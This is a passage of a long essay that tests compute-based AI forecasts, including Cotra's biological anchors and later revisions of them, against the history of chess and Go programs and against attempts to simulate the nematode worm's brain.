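The lifetime anchor is the closest to the older forecasts. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* reports Cotra's estimate that this much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She thought it was unlikely to be enough, because somebody would probably have trained a transformative model already at that price. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP, costing around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and treated amounts up to 10^27 as less likely than her anchors implied.

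At the other extreme, she estimated that the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 3×10^24 FLOP per second, or about 10^41 FLOP over a billion years. At that rate, they would have matched the computation in AlphaStar's entire training run in about a thirtieth of a second.

### What replaced the software lag

Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 could already produce transformative AI at some finite scale. Her forecast therefore has no software lag, and transformative AI arrives once a company can afford a large enough training run.

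She put the probability of this at about 90%, counting any amount of computation up to the evolution anchor. For the remaining 10%, she assumed nobody would develop transformative AI this century. She thought the 10% could reasonably be raised to 25%, but she couldn't see how to defend 50% or more.

One of her reasons was that neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. Evolution was also wasteful, because its populations were probably much larger than necessary and survival often depended on luck, whereas engineers can test directly for the abilities they want.

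A follower of McCarthy would disagree here, arguing that perhaps no amount of computation would turn GPT-3 into a scientist, just as none would have turned Eliza into GPT-3. Cotra answered that large models might acquire missing abilities, such as learning new skills quickly, simply by getting larger. She had some evidence that this happens, but nobody could test it at anything near the scale in question.

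The 90% figure also rests on the assumption that researchers have whatever data and training environments the model needs. Someone who thinks experience is the bottleneck could accept all of Cotra's figures for computation and still expect a long delay, because researchers would need a source for 32 million years of useful practice.

### The trend she studied least

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, companies to spend much more on their largest training runs, and better algorithms to halve the computation required every two or three years. Combining these trends with the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of her work.

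An early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that Cotra had spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on the trends. She admitted that she had studied algorithmic progress least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at classifying photographs had halved every 16 months.

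She assumed slower progress than that for transformative AI. Many researchers had worked directly on classifying photographs, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the computing power needed to train one. Improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. This argument is reasonable, but she should have assumed faster progress than in image classification, not slower.

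### Twelve orders of magnitude

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, revised the model to include AI systems that help with AI research. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His revision moved the median date about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s.

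John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model in 2025, checking its assumptions against newer data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used the results to explain why Cotra's median was, in his opinion, about twenty years too late. He wrote that she and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were roughly right about spending and chip prices, but their worst error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when Epoch's figure was 200%.

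Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP. The time needed to cover it is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years at the first rate, and
12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years at the second.

Applied from 2020, the first rate gives a date of about 2042 and the second about 2032. A threefold error in yearly growth therefore shifts the forecast by about ten years.

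But Cotra's median was 2052, not 2042, so her forecast probably didn't assume average growth of 3.6 times a year. Alexander may have mixed up two figures, since he also gives 3.6 as the yearly growth in physical computation alone, with algorithms contributing another factor of 3.0. Crox put the growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year and the actual growth at about 12. At 2.5 times a year, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which gives 2050, much closer to Cotra's forecast.

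The choice changes how much of the error is attributed to algorithms. The table shows how long the twelve orders of magnitude would take if Cotra had got only one of the two growth rates right. It assumes the original forecast used 30% a year for algorithms.

| Growth rate corrected | Using Alexander's figures | Using Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 years | 30 years |
| Physical computation only | 18 years | 17 years |
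| Algorithms only | 13 years | 16 years |
| Both | 12 years | 11 years |

By Alexander's figures, correcting the algorithms moves the forecast nine years earlier, while correcting the hardware moves it only four. By Crox's figures, the shifts are 14 and 13 years, so the forecast underestimated hardware almost as badly as algorithms. Algorithmic progress was the larger error in both cases, but only Alexander's figures support his view that it accounted for nearly all of the error.

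### How Crox reached 2030

Alexander also wrote that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once it uses Epoch's growth rates, but those rates were only half of what Crox changed. With the new growth rates alone, the date for automating the whole economy moved from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest of the change came from lowering the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32, a factor of 5,000. Crox estimated that the AI models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then calculated the new requirement using Davidson's model, which estimates how much more effective compute it takes to get from a small share of tasks to all of them. With both changes, his central estimate was 2028, and the average across his scenarios was 2030.

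Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to base on evidence. It is a judgment about what existing models can do, and it replaces the comparison with the brain. So the revised forecast keeps Cotra's way of adding up chips, money and algorithms, but not her biological anchors.

Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether 2030 is more accurate than 2052. Alexander judged Cotra's date by the current opinions of forecasters he takes seriously, whose estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, close to Cotra's date. The record does show that Cotra's growth rates were too low.

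### Which side does this favour?

Cotra expected AI to keep improving as companies used more computation for training, even without a new theory of intelligence, and that expectation has held up well. She described how a company could automate customer service calls by training a model on text from the internet, adjusting it on transcripts of real calls, and then improving it with people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used much the same sequence to make ChatGPT, released two years later.

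But better algorithms contributed far more than she expected. At 3.6 times a year, physical computation alone would take 21.6 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Including Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress shortens that by ten years. Someone who believes that algorithms determine the pace of progress can fairly point out that the most detailed hardware forecast of its time was wrong mainly because it underestimated them.

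But these improvements let researchers train the same networks with less computation, and many may work only in large models. They don't look much like the missing ideas McCarthy had in mind. If researchers found them because they had bigger computers, part of the forecast's error about algorithms came from misjudging hardware.

The record can't yet test Cotra's central assumption, that the algorithms of 2020 would have worked at some scale. Nobody is going to spend 10^35 FLOP training a model with six-year-old methods to find out. Even after allowing for better algorithms, companies are a long way from her larger anchors. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that was worth

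5×10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

with 2020 methods. This is more than 100,000 times the lifetime anchor, which has clearly failed. But it is only about a hundredth of the median for the short-horizon anchor, the next cheapest of the brain-sized networks.

Alexander confuses two meanings of "horizon" when he thinks the short-horizon anchor has failed too because METR's tests show that AI models can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon in her sense. If they can complete tasks that take people many hours, that is evidence for her anchors that require less computing power.

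Alexander also says that the choice of horizon matters little on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. But the forecast's medians for the shortest and longest horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than 12 years at the slower growth rate and almost seven years at the faster one.

### Was there a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky had predicted that some discovery would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant before its forecast date. Alexander thinks no such discovery has happened. He sees only one relevant break in the trends since 2020, when reasoning models appeared in 2024 and the length of tasks AI could handle began to grow faster. He doesn't think this was the kind of insight Yudkowsky meant.

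One critic replied that it was exactly that kind. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. The critic argued that reasoning accounted for much of the progress that would once have required extra training, and that it changed the relationship on which Cotra's forecast depended.

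Another reader thought this exaggerated the effect. A model that reasons at length uses more computation on every question. Past some point it costs more than hiring a person, so longer reasoning can't replace many orders of magnitude of training computation. On this view, reasoning moved AI ahead by a couple of years but left the long-run trend mostly unchanged.

The second reader seems closer to the truth about Cotra's model, because effective compute can account for a jump of that size. Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better. He expected that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones sooner, so he thought the date should be earlier in either case. Alexander gives him credit for this, though the methods that improved quickly were the existing ones.

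The critic also attacked the evolution anchor because over 90% of its computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms, and it is hard to see what most of them contributed to the human brain. Alexander had already argued in his review that the strange anchors hardly affected the result, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. This did not reassure the critic, because a method that produces one meaningless estimate may have produced others that are harder to recognise.

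Others doubted that correcting one number would have fixed the forecast. One reader suspected that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress and got an uncomfortably early date, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander said that almost no other research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020, which left her little room to choose. But she seems to have had some room, because, as the reader pointed out, in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 by making about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

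We can't know what Cotra would have done, but other people got much earlier dates from her model at the time. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described changing several of the model's inputs in 2022. After further discussion, he settled on a median of 2030 or earlier for human-level AI. He also objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for trends such as the price of computation, so her model understated the uncertainty. Cotra got 2052 from the same spreadsheet, which suggests that the date depends mostly on judgments the model leaves to its user.

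### Karnofsky's bounds

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had already argued that people shouldn't use the model to pick a year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that the model "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle, which he thought was probably false. He expected companies to develop transformative AI gradually, by combining narrower systems and improving their designs, rather than in one huge training run.

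In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky said that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made. She had not claimed that anybody would build AI by the brute-force method in her calculation.

The model implies that by 2060 companies could afford enormous training runs, even to train AI models ten times the size of a brain on tasks with long horizons. They would also have had forty years to solve any problems with data and algorithms, and a strong financial reason to do so. Karnofsky therefore put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50% and had trouble understanding estimates below 25% or above 75%.

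| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

This draws a more modest conclusion from the hardware trend than Moravec or Kurzweil did, and the errors in Cotra's growth rates weaken it less. If computing power becomes plentiful sooner than she expected, more time remains before 2060 to deal with everything else.

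Plentiful computing power makes it harder to explain why AI would still be missing in 2060, but a shortage of it in Cotra's model can't rule out an early arrival, because a better algorithm might need much less. Karnofsky acknowledged this, but he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, partly because he saw no reason to expect a completely new approach within 15 years. If effective compute grows at the rate Epoch measured, it will cover the twelve orders of magnitude around 2032 without such an approach.

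## Chess and Go as tests

Old chess programs still work, so people can run an old program on a new computer, or give a new program only as much computing power as an old computer had. This is close to rerunning the history of AI with worse algorithms or slower computers, which nobody can actually do. Forecasters have also predicted since the 1950s when computers would beat the best human players, and we now know when that happened in both chess and Go.

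Most chess programs use tree search. The program lists its legal moves, then the replies to each move, then the answers to each reply, and so on. Each level of the tree is one move by one player, called a ply. A program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of plies and scores each position it has reached with a formula called an evaluation function. The formula might give one point for a pawn and three for a knight, with adjustments for where the pieces stand. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming each player will choose the best move available.

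The Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated d points higher than an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point advantage gives 76%, and a 400-point advantage gives 91%. Ratings are only strictly comparable between players in the same pool, so a program's rating on a list of programs may differ from the rating it would earn against people.

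### Forty years instead of ten

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Like most early chess programmers, they wanted programs to imitate people by examining only the moves that seemed sensible. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that no program of this kind got past the level of a typical keen tournament player.

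In the 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkins, at Northwestern University, wrote a program that examined every legal move. They thought it played at a rating of 1400 to 1600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it could look slightly further ahead, which improved its play enough to win a tournament for players rated 1800 to 2000.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs studied how search depth affects playing strength by having versions of his chess computer, Belle, play each other at different depths. Hsu reports that measurements of this kind showed a gain of 200 to 300 rating points for each extra ply. With the best search methods of the time, each extra ply took about six times as much computation, so doubling the speed added roughly 75 to 115 points.

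Chess was unusually easy to forecast because programs improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since the first programs. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by the end of the decade, because programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year and the best human players were not. He was right, but he was extending a trend in ratings, which reflected better programs as well as faster computers.

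Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It had 480 specialized chips, examined 200 million positions a second, and typically looked 12 plies ahead, and much further in some lines. Hsu thought it probably judged any single position no better than a middling amateur.

This method relied on a very good algorithm, although it is usually called brute force. With about 38 legal moves in each position, there are about 10^19 sequences of 12 plies, and Deep Blue would have needed 1,600 years to examine them all. Alpha-beta pruning, which several people including McCarthy thought of in the 1950s, stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than another move. It reaches the same conclusion after about 4 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in 20 seconds. This reduces the work by a factor of more than two billion, far more than faster chips could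 have.

Once programmers had settled on this method, though, computing power largely determined how quickly chess programs improved. Moravec credited the progress to a few good ideas and "especially" to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences programs could explore. But the faster machine didn't always win. At the 1995 world computer championship, a Deep Blue prototype lost to Fritz, a program for personal computers, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*.

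### One-thirtieth of a brain

Moravec also used Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so an ordinary computer would have to perform

200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2×10^12 instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS, to match Deep Blue. His estimate for the brain, based on the retina, was 100 million MIPS, about thirty times as much. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were almost equally good, he concluded that the match supported his estimate.

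This is weak support, because Moravec chose the efficiency of one-thirtieth after he knew the result, and nobody had measured how efficiently people use their brains for chess. If Deep Blue had needed only 300,000 MIPS, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible, since the brain evolved to find food and deal with other people. The result would have counted against his estimate only if the machine had needed more than 100 million MIPS, his figure for the whole brain.

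The estimate of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue is also uncertain. Its chips had a peak speed of over a billion positions a second but lost most of that speed waiting for one another. Using the peak speed, Moravec would have estimated Deep Blue's computing power at about one-sixth of a brain's. A better program would change that fraction far more than using the peak speed does.

### New programs on old computers

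Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much computing power Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the 2010s, needs to reach Kasparov's rating of about 2850. He limited how many positions the program could examine, as a slower computer would, and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. It reached Kasparov's rating at a speed equivalent to 68 MIPS, which a personal computer from 1994 could achieve.

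If Moravec had done his calculation with Stockfish, he would have put Kasparov's efficiency at about one part in 1.5 million. Kasparov's brain was the same in both cases, so the result must depend mostly on how good the chess program is. Moravec's figure of one-thirtieth has no special significance, even if Hippke's speed is ten times too low.

Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on real computers. He now estimated that Stockfish would have needed a 1997 personal computer to match Kasparov, about nine years before the PC programs of the time reached that level. The true date may be earlier, because in his results Stockfish needs about 80,000 positions per move to match Kasparov, and a 1995 Pentium could examine that many in 13 seconds. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion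 positions in three minutes per move.

McCarthy argued that when a program needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand the task. Stockfish's programmers seem to have proved him right about Deep Blue, though they did it by improving the search, not by making the program think like Kasparov.

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano used Hippke's data to compare the contributions of hardware and software to winning the 1995 championship, which Fritz won. With modern software, winning would have taken about 50 times less computation than Fritz used, and with modern hardware, it would have cost less than a thousandth as much. By this measure hardware had improved more than software, even though many more people were working on software by then.

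Christiano then asked how programs had reached the strength of 2015. This time software mattered far more than hardware, because no practical amount of computing power would make the programs of 1995 play that well.

Both answers are correct, because extra computing power helps a program less as the program gets stronger. Hippke's 2021 results for Stockfish 8 show how quickly the benefit shrinks.

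| Positions examined per move | Increase in computing power | Rating gained | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 8 times | 813 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 546,000 | 16 times | 381 | 95 |
| 546,000 to 17.5 million | 32 times | 205 | 41 |

Suppose doubling an old program's speed now adds 40 points, and each further doubling adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 40, 20, 10 and so on, and their total never exceeds 80. If a new program is 300 points stronger, no faster computer will let the old program close the gap. But a faster computer is an excellent way to reach the old program's own level cheaply, if that is all we want.

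Charlie Steiner, another commenter, put this into a rough formula. He assumed that a rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, and that better software adds a constant amount each year. If computing power grows exponentially, then with suitable units

rating = log t + t, so the rate of improvement = 1/t + 1.

The first term in the rate comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware provides two-thirds of the improvement at t = 0.5 but only a fifth at t = 4. Steiner ignored all the constants and warned that other problems may behave differently. The chess program Houdini 3 kept gaining from extra computation for longer than Stockfish 8 did, so the curve depends on the program as well as the game.

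Tests of more recent programs gave similar results. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times as fast over the same period. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, and Hippke estimates that software accounted for 50% to 70% of the gain in rating. He tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less. He also tried Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't measure the gap.

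### What went into the better software

These comparisons count only the computing power that a program uses while it plays. Stockfish's developers also use computers to improve it, testing each change in thousands of fast games. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which also takes computing power to train. Christiano chose the earlier Stockfish 8 to keep this kind of computation out of his comparison. Some of what Hippke measured as better software between 2013 and 2021 therefore came from faster computers used in development, as people who think that hardware brings better algorithms would expect.

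Shulman replied to Steiner that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which suggests that programmers spend much of their time adapting software to faster machines. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank on the very slow computers of the 1980s. But Steiner answered that Stockfish still beats old programs with the same computing power, unless the computer is so old that it lacks the memory to load Stockfish. Chess programmers had therefore missed many improvements that their computers could have run.

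Chess programs that rely more heavily on neural networks fit Shulman's description better. Leela Chess Zero, for example, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s computer, and some large networks wouldn't run on such a computer.

### Why the same search failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Searching 12 plies with alpha-beta pruning would therefore mean examining about 250^6, or 2.4×10^14, positions. Deep Blue would have needed two weeks to do this for a single move.

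Evaluating positions is an even bigger problem. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces, but a Go stone is worth something only if the opponent can't capture it, and finding that out may require another long search. Ten or more groups of stones can be in doubt at once, each affecting the others. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

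In *Cracking Go*, Hsu predicted that brute force would produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years. He proposed using null-move pruning, in which the program checks whether a player would still be winning after giving up a turn, and stops searching that line if so. He calculated that with this technique, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could look 12 plies ahead in Go. Evaluating each of those positions properly might require searching up to a million more, but the machine could save some of this work by storing the result of a local battle until somebody played nearby.

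Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Newer chips would be 100 times as fast, connecting 480 of them would multiply the speed by at least another 100, and ten years of further progress would multiply it by 100 again. The machine would examine more than 100 trillion positions a second, though his "gut feeling" was that a trillion would be enough.

A computer beat one of the world's best Go players within ten years, as Hsu predicted, but it used a different method, which other people already preferred. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post replying to Hsu's article, argued that Monte Carlo tree search was the most promising approach. Hsu's machine might also have worked, but nobody built it.

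### Random games

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, does not need an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays thousands of games from it, choosing random legal moves for both sides, and records who wins each one. If random games end in a win 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better. The program then spends more time on the promising moves but still occasionally tries the others.

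Judging positions by random play improved Go programs dramatically, though it seems a poor method for a game of strategy. In 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9-by-9 board. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose colleagues at the University of Alberta developed Fuego, said that ten years earlier he hadn't expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime. He and two co-authors described the method in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014).

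Choosing Go moves by playing out random games required fast computers as well as a good idea. The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried it in 1993, but his program played like a beginner. By 2014 progress had slowed again, and on the full board the best programs still played only as well as strong amateurs. Computers kept getting faster during the slowdown, so Go programmers seem to have needed another idea.

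### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from human games to predict strong players' moves. The network predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then trained a "value network" to predict the winner from a given position, using 30 million positions from games the improved network played against itself.

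The policy network lets the search ignore most legal moves, and the value network lets it evaluate a position without playing to the end. One evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playing many games to the end with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Without any search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

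AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, four games to one. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, whereas Hsu had thought Go would require a million times more.

AlphaGo still needed a lot of hardware, because running a large neural network takes far more computation than adding up the values of chess pieces. The single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics chips, and won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat the single-machine version in 77% of their games. That is a gain of about 210 Elo points for 22 times as many graphics chips, or 47 points per doubling. The other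 programs didn't use graphics chips in this way, so we can't attribute AlphaGo's whole lead over them to its algorithm.

The version that beat Lee ran on 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. Each could perform at most about 9.2×10^13 simple 8-bit operations a second, for a total of 4.4×10^15. Moravec's Deep Blue argument gives an absurd result when applied to this machine.

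| Program | Standard reached | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's estimate for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Beat Kasparov | 3×10^12 | One-thirtieth |
| Stockfish 8, slowed down | Kasparov's rating | 7×10^7 | Less than a millionth |
| AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol | Up to 4.4×10^15 | 44 times |

If the winning machine's computing power is a measure of how much the human player's brain was using, Lee's brain was using 44 times the estimate for a human brain. We could avoid this result by raising the estimate or by saying that AlphaGo was inefficient. But if we accept inefficiency as an explanation for AlphaGo, we have to accept it for Deep Blue too, and then we can learn almost nothing about the brain from the chess match.

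### Less hardware to play, more to learn

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with a network that played at random. For each move, the program used the network to guide a search, which usually found a better move than the network would have chosen by itself. The researchers then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and the process repeated.

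After three days of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It played on four TPUs, while the earlier version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

Much of the improvement came from the network's design. The researchers trained four networks on the same games and found that a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. If each doubling of hardware added 47 points, as it did for the first AlphaGo, matching both gains would take about 25 doublings, or a 30-million-fold increase. The gain from each doubling would probably shrink long before that.

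This looks like a clear victory for algorithms, but the four TPUs were only what AlphaGo Zero needed to play. In its first three days it played 4.9 million training games against itself, thinking for about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, one such machine would have needed

4,900,000 × 200 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 390 million seconds,

or over 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have used the equivalent of about 1,500 of these machines, or 6,000 TPUs. The better algorithm let DeepMind use an enormous amount of computing power productively during training, so the finished program needed much less.

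Search was also important. Without it, the 40-day network played at a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with it. Sutton's two general methods, search and learning, were both necessary, and people had to work out how to combine them.

Kosoy questioned whether progress is mostly a matter of hardware, using AlphaGo as an example. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computing power. Nobody has tried, but Hsu's plan gives some idea of how large an advantage alpha-beta pruning would have needed.

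### Beyond the board

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Starting with only the rules, it reached a superhuman level in each within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In chess it beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, though it used far more computation on each position. Three years earlier, Schaeffer and his co-authors had written that nobody had found a successful way for a program to learn a new game from its rules.

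AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. A person who learns a second board game, by contrast, can use some of what they learned from the first.

The algorithm also depends on the exact rules and clear results that make practice easy in games and mathematics. AlphaZero also has complete information about the board, while people often have to decide without knowing all the facts. It still needs the rules after training because its search simulates moves before choosing one, whereas someone running a school can't simulate the next ten years 1,600 times before each decision.

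Even a Go program that is far better than people can have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, mainly by getting it to misjudge a large ring of stones. Amateur players could easily beat the attacking program, and one strong amateur learned its method and used it to beat KataGo himself. KataGo had trained on millions of practice games without learning to recognize a danger that an ordinary club player would notice.

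## Small animal brains as a test

Insects and worms have very small brains, yet they find food, avoid danger and learn from experience. If computing power were the only limit on machines, computers far more powerful than those brains should already be able to do the same.

The margin is much larger here than in comparisons with people, where the usual brain estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, has only 302 neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. At the higher rate, the worm's neurons would take

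302 × 4,000,000 ≈ 1.2×10^9 operations per second.

A $1,000 graphics card from 2025 can perform about 46,000 times as many. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the card would still be fast enough.

### From slug to monkey

Moravec used his comparison with the retina to match computers with animals. In 1998, he rated Navlab, a self-driving van with a 100-MIPS computer, as equal to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. In 2000, he described how robots had advanced along this scale of animals and how he expected them to continue.

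| Computer speed | Animal | What robots did, or would do |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 MIPS | Slug | Took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles (1980) |
| 10 MIPS | Average insect | Mapped corridors as they drove (early 1990s) |
| 1,000 MIPS | Guppy | Built detailed three-dimensional maps (2000) |
| 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Would do almost any simple chore (perhaps by 2010) |
| 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Would learn from success and failure |
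| 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Would rehearse tasks in a mental simulation |

The animal names correspond only roughly to levels of computing power. Moravec's figure for the human brain works out to about 67,000 MIPS per gram. At that rate, a mouse's 0.4-gram brain would have 27,000 MIPS instead of 100,000.

The early robots matched these animals only in the skill their designers had chosen. Navlab could follow a road, but it couldn't find food, find a mate or dodge a hand, as a housefly can. In 2004, Moravec wrote that the company Seegrid was building vehicles with about the brainpower of a guppy. They steered themselves by sight, which is a small part of what a guppy does. Some robots were also unreliable, and customers in the 1990s rejected ones that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs.

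Moravec expected the lizard-like robots of 2010 to handle only situations that their programs covered, and often to work inefficiently or not at all. Even robots this limited had not appeared by 2010, although computers had become as powerful as he predicted.

Robots can do much more in 2026. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and experimental robots controlled by models such as π0.5 can clean unfamiliar kitchens. But robots' computers have improved far more than their behaviour. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a robot computer released in 2022, performs up to 2.75×10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is more than Moravec's estimate for a human brain, yet no robot could survive in a field as a mouse does.

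Robots are held back partly by their motors, batteries and hands, and partly by having little experience to learn from. But the order of progress is still hard to reconcile with Moravec's scale. He expected machines to repeat the evolution of vertebrates, and wrote that this path "demands no great theories or insights". Instead, language models learned to write software and prove theorems while robots were still worse than mice at getting around. Machines advanced first in areas where people had already recorded a lot of material they could learn from.

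### A worm with 302 neurons

A simulated animal doesn't need motors or batteries, and the worm is the obvious one to start with. It crawls, searches for food, follows gradients of salt and temperature, and learns to avoid smells that have accompanied harm. In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of its nervous system. They had spent 15 years on it, mostly tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images.

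Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces a worm's general behavior. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) recounts the attempts. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that reacted to pokes on the head but did little else. Nobody had measured the electrical properties of the neurons, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. In 2011, David Dalrymple was working at MIT on a way to collect the missing measurements. He wrote that year that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012.

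The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project that also began around 2011. Its February 2026 roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a working simulation in which 302 identical neurons drive 95 muscles in a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. A run covering 15 milliseconds of the worm's life produces movement. The body doesn't yet send signals back to the neurons, and the project hoped to add a sense of touch by December 2026.

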